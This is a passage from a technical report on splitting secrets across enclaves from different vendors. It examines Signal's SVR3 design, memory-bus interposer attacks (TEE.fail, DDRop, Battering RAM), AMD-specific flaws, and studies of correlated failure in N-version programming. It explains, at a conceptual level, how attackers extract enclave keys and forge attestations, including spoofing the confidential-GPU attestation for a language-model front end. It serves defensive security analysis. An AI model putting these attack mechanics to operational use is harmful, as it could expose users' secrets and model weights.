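The limit on guesses fails if an attacker can roll back an enclave's count of past guesses. If the enclave saved its count to disk, even encrypted, the host could replace the file with an older copy. SVR3 therefore keeps everything in the enclave's memory and never writes it to disk. This is practical because each user takes up so little space. In tests, 100 million users needed 18.5 GB per server. But memory is lost when a machine crashes, so each domain runs several copies of the database, called replicas.

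The replicas stay synchronized through a modified version of Raft, a standard protocol for keeping a shared log consistent across machines. In ordinary Raft, a leader sends each new entry to the other machines, and the entry is committed once a majority of the group has stored it. A cloud operator could attack ordinary Raft with an interposer, a device placed between a processor and its memory, by replacing part of the leader's memory with an older copy. The leader would lose its record of the latest guess and write a new one in the same place in the log. The other machines would accept it because ordinary Raft doesn't compare the contents of entries, and the attacker could repeat this to make unlimited guesses.

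Connell and colleagues made three changes to prevent this:

- Each entry includes a hash that depends on all earlier entries, so a machine can detect that the leader's history differs from its own.
- More than a simple majority has to agree. In the production design, with seven replicas and a tolerance of two, five have to agree. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three machines. If an attacker has rolled back two machines, at least one machine in the overlap still remembers the guess.
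- The replicas first promise not to delete an entry, and the leader commits it only after five of them have promised.

With ordinary majorities of four out of seven, two groups might share only one machine, and rolling back that one would be enough. With the larger groups, the system can continue after only two crashes instead of three. The promises also add a round of messages to every request.

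A tree of hashes over the log and the database also stops an attacker from restoring one user's old count while leaving the log alone. This assumes that an attacker can only replace whole pages of memory, usually about 4,000 bytes each. But SGX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks, and someone with physical access can replay old blocks individually. Connell and colleagues describe a fix for SGX and SEV-SNP that restarts a sensitive calculation if anything interrupts it, which they estimate would add at most 36.6 milliseconds. Their implementation did not include it, and they had no equivalent for Nitro. A cloud operator with the right equipment might therefore be able to reset the count in its own domain, though the other two domains would still stop after u guesses.

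Replicating the keys within each domain creates a problem that Secret Network also had. A new server joins by attesting that it runs the same code, and an existing replica then sends it the whole database. Someone who could forge an attestation and connect to the group, most plausibly an insider at Signal, would get all of that domain's keys without rolling anything back. The Azure servers used Intel's Ice Lake processors, which belong to the same third generation of Xeon that WireTap attacked. The modified Raft doesn't prevent this attack, but the split between vendors limits the damage, because the forger would have only one of the three keys needed for each user.

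### Moving users to new code

An enclave in SVR3 shares its data only with enclaves that have the same measurement. Otherwise a malicious administrator could release a version that copies and leaks the database. The rule also stops Signal from copying the data into an honest new version, so users' phones have to move it. Each release of the app lists the enclave measurements it accepts. When a new enclave version comes out, the updated app takes the secret from its own storage, or recovers it from the old servers, and stores it on the new ones.

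Connell and colleagues found that a new release takes about 90 days to reach all users, and Signal has to run both versions of the service during that time. Signal can afford the second set of servers, but a bug in the old enclave code also remains exploitable for those 90 days. Fixing a flaw in the processors' firmware is quicker because the code stays the same, so Signal can add patched servers to each group and then shut the old ones down.

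But a patch doesn't stop an attacker from using keys they have already stolen. The two published versions of the paper treat this differently. The conference version assumes that an attacker won't compromise all three domains within the time it takes to discover a flaw and replace the affected enclaves. The full version assumes that an attacker won't compromise all three between one rekeying and the next. In a rekeying, the phone stores the secret under new keys and the domains delete the old ones. The design needs the second assumption, because stolen keys stay useful until the user rekeys.

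Rekeying, SVR3's form of share refresh, required users to enter their PIN again, so doing it every week would have annoyed them. Connell and colleagues planned to let the keys change without the user's involvement.

### What the split costs

Storing a key took 365 milliseconds on average, and recovering one took almost exactly as long. Waiting for the servers to respond accounted for 69.3% of this, or about 250 milliseconds, and checking the three attestations for 29.9%, or about 110. The cryptography on the phone took very little time. The servers also had little to compute: with a single SGX server and no messages between replicas, Connell and colleagues measured 1.47 milliseconds per request. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from networks and attestation. Since people recover a key perhaps once every few years, a delay of about a third of a second matters little.

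These measurements come from Signal's staging system, a trial version for 10 million users with five replicas per domain and a tolerance of one. Signal wrote the *svr3 osdi24 client* (2024) solely to collect the paper's performance data. The staging servers cost $2,110 a month, which gives the paper's figure of $0.0025 per user per year. Connell and colleagues used the clouds' published prices to estimate a cost of $37,663 a month, or $0.0009 per user per year, for the production system, which has seven larger replicas per domain and room for over 500 million users.

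By the same rough estimate, the Azure part would cost about $14,200 a month, so adding the other two vendors costs about $23,500 more. That is trivial for a service of this size. The estimate leaves out the engineers' time, which was probably the larger expense. Each enclave type has its own form of attestation, and for AMD's the team had to build a stripped-down virtual machine that can run only the recovery service. The cost is low partly because each recovery needs only one small calculation per domain, so these figures are little guide to the cost of splitting a secret that enclaves use all the time.

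### How independent the three domains are

Connell and colleagues assume that an attacker is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in all three domains between two rekeyings. They argue that vendors patch many flaws quickly, but they don't measure how independent the domains are. Their description of the hardware, as of June 2024, gives some idea:

| Domain | Enclave vendor | Processor | Operator | Enclave code |
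|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | Intel | Intel | Microsoft | Signal |
| Google Cloud | AMD | AMD | Google | Signal |
| AWS | Amazon | Intel | Amazon | Signal |

The AWS enclaves ran on m5 machines, which have Intel processors, as did the staging system, which used an m5.xlarge. Two of the three domains therefore used Intel chips. This is safer than using two SGX domains, because Nitro separates its enclaves with Amazon's hypervisor and gives them their own processor cores, so most attacks on SGX would not carry over. A more basic flaw in Intel's processors could still affect both. The m5 machines may also have lacked memory encryption. Connell and colleagues require it of an enclave, but for Nitro they mention it only on machines with Amazon's own Graviton processors. They were considering a move to Graviton, which would have dealt with both problems.

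Amazon's double role as vendor and operator weakens its domain further, because Amazon controls the hypervisor that is supposed to keep it out. Google's role is less clear. *SVR3: Support production enclaves* (moiseev-signal, 2024), a change to Signal's code, shows that the app checks the AMD machines partly through a TPM, a component that records which software a machine has started, and carries a root certificate from Google for this purpose. If Google vouches for these records, it too is more than an ordinary operator in its domain.

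Signal made the domains more independent during development. Its AMD enclaves were originally in Azure alongside the SGX ones, which would have put two of the three shares on Microsoft's machines. According to Signal's 2024 release notes, SVR3 then added support for AMD enclaves on Google Cloud and dropped it on Azure. All three operators are still subject to American legal orders, and later physical attacks have affected both Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

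The most serious common cause of failure is probably Signal itself. All three domains run the same enclave program, about 8,800 lines of C++, a language in which small memory errors often become security holes. If a specially made request could make the program return part of its memory, an attacker could use it on all three types of hardware at once. Attestation wouldn't help, because it would correctly confirm that every enclave was running the code Signal had published. Signal also writes the app, which handles both the PIN and the recovered secret.

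Connell and colleagues rely on outsiders reading the published code, and the security firm NCC Group audited SVR2, which uses the same consensus protocol. Those precautions are sensible. Having two teams write the enclave program in different languages would have addressed the problem more directly, but it would have cost far more than the servers.

### What became of SVR3

SVR3 got at least as far as production servers. Signal warned in an early entry in *Releases*, the release notes for a code library that its apps share, that SVR3 was experimental and should not be used yet. Signal added settings for three production domains to the library in May 2024 and a function for migrating secrets in July.

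In the paper they presented that month, Connell and colleagues call SVR3 the first deployed system of its kind. They report that "a part of SVR3" had reached millions of users but that the full system was still being deployed. The only part certainly in use was the new consensus protocol, which SVR2 ran on SGX alone, so it is unclear whether Signal ever split an ordinary user's secret across the three vendors.

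On 31 January 2025, Signal removed a deprecated field called svr3Credentials from its server code. The field's name suggests that it gave apps the credentials to log in to SVR3. The developers did not explain the change. The library's release notes from later in 2025 list new enclaves for SVR2 and a new service called SVR-B, and no longer mention SVR3. The server's configuration from mid-2025 also has entries for SVR2 and SVR-B.

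SVR-B supports the message backups that Signal introduced in September 2025. The backups are optional, and a 64-character recovery key protects them, according to a Signal announcement quoted in *Secure Signal Backups*. The key is far too long to guess, so the enclaves serve a different purpose here. Connell (2026) explains in *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* that the recovery key has to stay the same so that users can restore old backups. An attacker who collected copies of the backups for years and then obtained the key could therefore read all of them, including messages the user had since deleted. To prevent this, Signal mixes a second secret into the encryption of each backup and stores it in the enclaves, which overwrite it when the next backup arrives. This makes the old backup unreadable even with the recovery key. Someone who broke the enclaves could save the second secrets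 before they were overwritten, but would still need each user's recovery key to read anything.

SVR2 and SVR-B both seem to be running today. Their enclave settings changed again in early 2026, according to *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal*, a changelog kept by the Linux distribution openSUSE. SVR2 runs on SGX. SVR-B probably does too, because Connell calls it a new deployment of Signal's existing system, which by then was SVR2, but he doesn't name the enclave type. The iPhone app's *BackupPurpose.swift* (2025) fetches data from SVR-B but doesn't show which hardware it runs on, and *SgxWebsocketConfigurator.swift* (2023) shows only that the app can still connect to SGX enclaves.

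The secrets that Signal's users protect with a PIN therefore appear to depend on Intel alone, as they did in 2019. To get them, an attacker who broke SGX would at most have to search through the possible PINs. *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit* (Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers, 2026) warns that some proposals for backup systems have a similar dependence, relying on the enclave vendors' certificates in such a way that the theft of a few keys would be catastrophic. It proposes replacing the backup servers regularly and having each new one generate its own keys. This limits how long a stolen key stays useful, without requiring anyone to keep three kinds of enclave running.

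## TEE.fail and other attacks that reach several vendors

Signal's three-vendor design assumed that an attacker would need a separate flaw for each vendor's enclaves. TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, weakens that assumption because the same device and approach worked against Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The device is an interposer that records traffic between the processor and its memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

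### How repeated ciphertexts reveal a key

A server with enclaves encrypts data in 16-byte blocks on its way from the processor to memory. The encryption is deterministic. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same data to the same address again sends the same ciphertext across the memory bus. Suppose a program writes a 0 or a 1 to one address four times, and an observer records the ciphertexts A, B, B, A. The observer can't decrypt them but can infer that the data is either 0110 or 1001, and learning any one of the four bits reveals the other three.

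*TEE.fail* (2025) describes this technique as building a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext. It works only where the data can take few values. A whole signing key has far too many possible values, but software handles keys in small pieces. To sign a message, a program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a one-time random number r. It first prepares a table of multiples of the point, then works through r a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry at each step. With four bits at a time, each fetch has only 16 possible results. An observer who knows which ciphertext belongs to which entry learns four bits of r at each step.

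A Schnorr signature is r + cs, where s is the signing key and c is public, so anyone who learns r can work out s. In the earlier example, s = 11 and c = 4, modulo 17. If r = 3, the signature is 3 + 44 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17. Subtracting r gives 10. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 13 modulo 17, so the result is 130, which reduces to 11, the key. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a different formula with the same weakness, and Chuang and colleagues had to observe only one signature to recover the key.

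SGX on PCs encrypted memory non-deterministically and detected attempts to restore old data, but it could cover only 512 MB. According to Chuang and colleagues, the server version dropped both protections to cover up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine, so today's processors will always have this weakness.

### What the researchers recovered

On Intel machines, the researchers attacked the Provisioning Certification Enclave, the small Intel program that certifies each machine's attestation key. They extracted its signing key from a server that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key they could certify their own attestation keys and sign quotes for SGX or TDX enclaves that did not exist. The same method also extracted a private key from Secret Network's enclave, so hardening Intel's own programs would not have been enough.

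On AMD, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. The processor was a Zen 5, AMD's newest server design at the time, with a feature called ciphertext hiding. On older AMD servers, the hypervisor could read a virtual machine's encrypted memory and look for repeats without extra hardware. Ciphertext hiding prevents this, but it has no effect on a device outside the chip. OpenSSL's code was also constant-time, meaning that it takes equally long whatever the key is. This protects against attackers who measure how long the code takes to run, but not against those who can recognise the values themselves.

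Chuang and colleagues do not report forging an AMD attestation. A likely reason is that AMD's attestation key stays in a separate security processor, whereas Intel's signing program runs in the same encrypted memory as everything else. With TEE.fail, an attacker could steal a share of a split key from an AMD or Intel server they had opened up, but they could pose only as an Intel server elsewhere, not as an AMD one.

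The researchers also got past the attestation of NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, without extracting any NVIDIA key. A confidential GPU needs a CPU enclave as its host, as *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains, and the GPU's attestation runs through that host. The attestation shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in its protected mode, but the user depends on the CPU's quote for evidence that this GPU is attached to the machine asking for the secret. Once the researchers could forge the quote, they presented the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. They did this with a host for Jupyter programming notebooks and a chat front end for a language model, both built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection. A developer who relied on these attestations to release the key to a model's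 weights would have sent it to an ordinary computer.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, wrote that TEE.fail defeats the protections "from all three chipmakers". That is true, but NVIDIA's protection failed because it depended on Intel. Giving one share of a key to a TDX machine and another to the NVIDIA GPU inside it would therefore not protect the shares independently. The H100, NVIDIA's first widely available confidential GPU, doesn't encrypt its own memory, but an interposer in a memory slot can't reach that memory because it is in the same package as the GPU. The H100's successor, the B100, adds memory encryption.

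### Interposers before and after TEE.fail

Attacks on the memory bus once seemed to require a well-funded laboratory. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which addresses an enclave used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Chuang and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Four much cheaper attacks followed, all within a year of one another.

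| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | What the interposer does | Shown on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Records traffic | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Redirects accesses | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Records traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 |

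WireTap used the same dictionary technique as TEE.fail on an older generation of memory. Battering RAM changes the memory signals instead of only recording them, so that a request for one address reaches another, which gives access to protected memory. It grew out of BadRAM, a 2024 attack that Intel and AMD answered with software fixes. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), AMD's firmware now checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory and reports in the attestation that it has done so. Battering RAM worked despite those fixes, and KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind it, describes the cause as a weakness in the hardware architecture that software can't easily repair.

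DDR5, the memory in current servers, has a redesigned command format that blocks the technique used in Battering RAM. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by preventing some writes from taking effect. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly. Neither Intel's nor AMD's server enclaves guarantee freshness, which means that a read returns the most recently written data.

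On TDX, the researchers used stale data to take control of the tables that decide which virtual machine may use which memory. This let them switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read everything in it. They could also give a malicious virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so that it passed attestation. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode blocks the attack on other customers' machines but not the forged measurement. The published results on AMD are more limited. DDRop interferes with protected virtual machines there, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forged attestation only for TDX.

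Dropped writes could also undo a count of PIN guesses, which is the kind of attack that Signal designed its modified Raft to survive.

DDRop removes a practical drawback of the recording attacks. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that TEE.fail had to slow the memory bus to suit old laboratory equipment, and an alert operator might notice the slowdown. DDRop runs at full speed, and after one short visit to install the device, the attacker can do the rest through software.

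### Which attacks have worked on which vendors

Besides interposers, attackers can use malicious interrupts. A host must be able to interrupt a virtual machine, for example when a network packet arrives, and it can abuse this by sending false interrupts that make the machine's own software change data at the wrong moment. Heckler did this to TDX in 2024, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, cites WeSee, by largely the same researchers as Heckler, as a similar attack on SEV-SNP. A host can also interrupt a program often enough to follow it almost one instruction at a time. TDXdown did this to TDX, and SEV-Step did it to AMD's enclaves. *AEX-NStep* (2025) attacks SGX by counting interrupts.

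Ciphertext side channels exploit the repeated ciphertext described above. On AMD's older servers, a malicious hypervisor could use them with software alone. Unmitigated Risk lists one such attack from 2024, HyperTheft, that extracted the weights of AI models, so these attacks can expose a developer's weights as well as the key. On Intel, the attacks described here needed an interposer.

Transient execution attacks exploit the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions early, on a guess, and accesses data it should not have. Foreshadow and Downfall worked on SGX, and Skyfall, published in November 2026, works on SEV-SNP. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a flaw of this type that affects processors from all three companies. Attacks using this flaw target web browsers, language runtimes and the operating system kernel, and nobody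 has demonstrated one against an enclave.

Power attacks measure a chip's power use, and fault attacks disturb its power supply until it makes an error the attacker can exploit. Plundervolt caused faults in SGX by lowering the processor's voltage, and PLATYPUS measured the power use of Intel's processors from software. On AMD chips, researchers have used precisely timed voltage or clock glitches to make the security processor accept malicious firmware.

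| Class | Intel SGX and TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA | Amazon Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory interposition | WireTap, Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | Battering RAM, TEE.fail, DDRop | – | – |
| Malicious interrupts | Heckler, TDXdown, AEX-NStep | WeSee, SEV-Step | – | Outside the design |
| Ciphertext side channels | With an interposer | From software on older chips; with an interposer on new ones | – | – |
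| Transient execution | Foreshadow, Downfall | Skyfall | Arm processors, but not CCA | – |
| Power and faults | Plundervolt, PLATYPUS | Glitching of the security processor | – | – |
| Flaws specific to one vendor | ÆPIC Leak | CacheWarp, Mior, BadFuse | – | – |

A dash means that none of these attacks has been shown on that hardware, which is not evidence that the hardware would resist them. *RealmEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring Arm's protected virtual machines, describes CCA as encrypting memory whenever data leaves the processor's caches, and concludes that someone with physical access can't recover the plaintext. TEE.fail gives reason to doubt that conclusion, because it recovered keys without breaking the encryption. CCA's resistance to a similar attack depends on whether its encryption hides repeated values and detects old data. The CCA column may be empty only because researchers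 have had little CCA hardware to test.

Nitro's column is empty for a different reason. Interrupts come from Amazon's hypervisor, which a Nitro customer has to trust anyway, so the design doesn't try to prevent attacks by it. Outsiders also can't buy a Nitro server to experiment on, which makes a home-built attack harder but means fewer people have tried. On machines without memory encryption, an attacker inside Amazon could use an interposer to read the data unencrypted.

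A class of attack that covers both Intel and AMD can still need a separate exploit for each. WeSee abuses a type of interrupt that exists only on AMD, so an attacker with a working exploit for TDX would still have to develop another for SEV-SNP. This fits Xu and colleagues' assumption that different hardware needs different exploits. Interposers fit it much less well, because Intel and AMD servers take the same standard memory modules and both vendors left out the same protections so that they could encrypt large amounts of memory. The software side of the attack still differs between them, but much of the work carries over.

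### Flaws that stayed with one vendor

ÆPIC Leak, the Intel flaw that exposed Secret Network's seed, had no AMD counterpart. In 2023, CacheWarp used a flaw in AMD's processors to become the first software attack to break the integrity of SEV-SNP. It let the hypervisor discard a virtual machine's recent writes before they reached memory, so the machine kept using old data. DDRop has much the same effect, but it acts on the memory module, so it affects Intel as well.

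Several attacks from 2026 also affect AMD alone. While SEV-SNP is starting, Mior interferes with AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the processor. As a result, part of the table that records who owns each page of memory is never filled in. The host can then read and change a virtual machine's memory, or make a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless one. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, classes it as a software-only attack. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, and ciphertext hiding did not stop it. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, which a cloud company has on every server it owns.

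*SKYFALL* traces its attack to a shortcut that AMD's processors use to look up data in their cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine whose kernel they had altered to pause at the right moment. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse, a software-only attack that extracts a chip's root secret on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from this secret and the firmware version, so that breaking old firmware should not reveal the key for newer firmware. An attacker who has the root secret can sign reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest patches does not help a verifier on those chips.

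Splitting a key across vendors works well against flaws like these. An attacker using Mior, Skyfall or BadFuse could take the share on an AMD machine, but these attacks would not get them the share on an Intel machine. AMD also treats Mior and Skyfall as flaws it should fix. It dated the first firmware and microcode fixes to August 2026 and planned to give server makers the rest in November and December.

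### Why the vendors will not fix physical attacks

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix TEE.fail, and both consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel had taken the same position on WireTap, and AMD states its position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that both companies responded similarly to Battering RAM, and that Intel urged its customers to protect their servers physically.

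AMD's threat model is consistent, but Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Under this model, a cloud company might use its software to spy on customers but would not open its own servers to do so. This assumption makes sense only if the expected attacker is a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor remotely, or a junior administrator without a key to the server room.

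Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Rob Stubbs, a reader, commented on the post that enclaves mainly protect against malicious software on the same machine, and that resisting physical attack requires the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, which are devices built to guard keys. Stubbs is right about what the technology can do, but Schneier's complaint is still fair because vendors and cloud companies promote enclaves as protection from the cloud provider, and many customers use them for that purpose.

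Users sometimes tacitly accept the narrower promise. When researchers published a timing attack on TDX in October 2025, Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) concluded that its products were safe because they ran at cloud providers it trusted not to tamper with the hypervisor. That may well be true, but Flashbots is then relying on trust rather than the enclave to keep the provider out. Intel responded to another side channel, in *TDXRay* (2026), by putting the responsibility on programmers. It said software inside the enclave can avoid the leak by following Intel's guidance, since the attack relies on memory accesses that depend on secret data.

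One partial remedy for recording attacks is also up to programmers. A press account quoted under Schneier's post suggests adding a changing 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, so that no block repeats. This would double the memory the protected data uses, and it would not stop DDRop, since an old block with its old counter still decrypts.

### Separate buildings

Splitting a key still helps when Intel and AMD share a weakness, because an interposer works on one server at a time and someone has to install it. If three operators hold the shares, the attacker needs to get into three buildings with different guards and staff.

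Assume, pessimistically, that an attacker who reaches a server always gets its share. Suppose the attacker has a 0.05 probability of getting into any one operator's building, independently of the others. This probability is invented, like the earlier numbers.

| Where the three shares are | 2-of-3 split exposed | 3-of-3 split exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All with one operator | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One with each of three operators | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

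If one operator runs all the hardware, using three vendors adds nothing against this attacker, because a technician who can open one rack can probably open the next. The split does work if three different operators run the enclaves, even though every enclave has the same weakness. Against interposers, the independence that was supposed to come from the vendors comes from the operators. Signal's design had separate operators, but CoVault's lacks this separation because its enclaves share a data centre.

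This defense fails completely where strangers host the machines, as on an open blockchain, because an attacker can buy a server of each type.

A split key can be stolen even from a company that uses only reputable clouds, if the company releases shares to any enclave with a valid attestation. An attacker can extract an attestation key from their own Intel server and use it to request the Intel share. BadFuse offers a similar way to get the AMD share, using a second-hand Milan server. The attacker never has to touch the company's real machines in their guarded buildings. Chuang and colleagues recommend location checks and lists of approved processors, which blockchains have turned to. A list is practical for a split key because it may involve only a handful of servers.

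SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which adds attestation to the usual protocol for encrypted internet connections. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. Because the flaw is in the protocol, shares delivered over it to Intel, AMD and Arm machines would all be exposed to the same attack.

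Share refresh also helps less here than against a flaw the vendor can repair. An interposer that stays in place can capture each new share as it arrives, so operators would have to inspect or replace their servers as well.

De Meulemeester and colleagues note that an attacker can get physical access without a break-in, through rogue technicians or contractors, legal compulsion, or tampering in the supply chain. A supply-chain attacker could plant an interposer or swap in a modified memory module before delivery. If three operators buy memory from the same supplier, one person there could tamper with modules bound for all three.

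## The 27-version experiment and what it says about independent failure

Tampering at a shared memory supplier would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause breaks several supposedly independent parts at once. Nobody has measured how often such causes would break enclaves from different vendors. Software engineers faced a similar question when they began using N-version programming in aircraft and railway signalling. Separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output when they differ. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand runs will fail together once in a million.

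### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

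Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together in 704 tests, compared with less than one expected. In two tests, eight failed at once. This weakens the case for a 3-of-3 split, whose advantage depends on triple failures being extremely rare.

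The students had not copied from each other, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. One fault arose in deciding whether three points lay on a straight line. A program could do this by checking the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed each of those times.

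Having several versions still helped. Groups of three with majority voting failed at an average rate of 0.00004, about 18 times lower than the rate for a single program. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) also reports that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

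### The objections

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, almost five years after first presenting the results.

The critics blamed a casual programming process and too little testing. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics also thought that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ. Knight and Leveson had deliberately kept it short by leaving out instructions on how to solve the problem. UCLA's own 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms, which makes programs more alike.

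UCLA's strongest evidence was that the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance included only one identical pair. However, quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson had found in their own versions, and UCLA had not published a test for that. A later NASA experiment tested for it with 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in the analysis. The test also rejected independence, though groups of three again did much better than single programs, with a failure rate of 0.0002 compared with 0.006.

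Students wrote the programs, which were small, and Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their result might not extend to other programs. But anyone who claims that separately built systems fail independently now needs evidence.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proposed an explanation, that some inputs are hard for everyone. In their model, an input's difficulty is the proportion of programs that would fail on it, out of all those that teams might write.

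Suppose that one input in 100 is hard, that half of all possible programs fail on it, and that every program handles the other 99 correctly. A single program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Two programs written with no contact at all both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025. Multiplying their failure rates would have given 0.000025, which is a hundred times too low. In general, if θ is the difficulty of a random input:

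P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, when one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

For enclaves, the equivalent of a hard input is a kind of attack that is hard for any chip designer to prevent. Memory-bus attacks are one example. Intel and AMD both gave up the same protections against them, and could do so without sharing any code or staff.

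Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, and the variance is replaced by the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. If method A's programs fail half the time on one input in 100, method B's fail half the time on a different one, and neither fails on any other input, each program still fails with probability 0.005, but the two never fail together. Littlewood and colleagues suspect that such better-than-independent results may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, since nobody can show in advance that a real system has them. They also conclude, more practically, that using two different methods should work better than using one method twice, provided both are equally good on average.

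That conclusion applies to systems that fail only when every version fails, as a 3-of-3 split does. It doesn't apply to 2-of-3 systems, where mixing methods can make failure more likely. For a 3-of-3 split, it favours adding an enclave that works on a different principle, such as Nitro, over a third virtual machine with encrypted memory. But if the different enclave is also much weaker, the split could still be worse.

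These models assume that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability still applies because the defender doesn't know what the attacker will try or when it will work. This is right, but random testing makes shared flaws look less dangerous than they are. An input that defeats eight programs might come up twice in a million random tests, but an attacker who knew about it could use it every time. In Littlewood and Strigini's example of the internet's 13 root name servers, having to guess a separate password for each would multiply an attacker's work by 13. If all of them had the same back door, breaking into all 13 would take little more work than breaking into one.

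### Flaws that operating systems share

Data on operating systems are closer to the enclave case because they concern security flaws in commercial products. *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 2,270 flaws reported in 11 operating systems between 1994 and 2011 and counted how many affected more than one system.

| Pair | Flaws in the first | Flaws in the second | Shared |
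|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | 495 | 560 | 265 |
| OpenBSD and NetBSD | 153 | 143 | 45 |
| Debian and Red Hat | 213 | 444 | 66 |
| OpenBSD and Windows Server 2003 | 153 | 560 | 2 |
| Debian and Windows Server 2003 | 213 | 560 | 1 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 | 90 | 0 |

Operating systems from different families shared very few flaws. Only seven flaws affected four or more systems, excluding flaws in applications and those that an attacker can't exploit remotely. Three of the seven could give an attacker control of the machine. Most of the others could only disrupt service and were in the code for the internet's basic protocols, which operating systems often copy from one another.

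In *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (2019), Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues studied six server systems from 2012 to 2017. Windows shared no flaws with the other five. But 330 of the 416 flaws in Novell's version of Linux also affected Ubuntu, mostly because both use the Linux kernel. The flaw database lists the kernel as a separate product, so Gorbenko and colleagues suspect that the earlier study missed many such shared flaws. Enclaves have hidden dependencies too. TDX, for example, relies on an SGX enclave for its attestations.

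These studies give some support to splitting a secret across vendors whose designs have little in common. But they count only known flaws, and enclaves may have more in common than Windows and OpenBSD do. The counts could also overstate the danger, because an exploit for a shared flaw doesn't always work on every affected system. Garcia and colleagues pessimistically assume that it does.

### What a common cause does to a split

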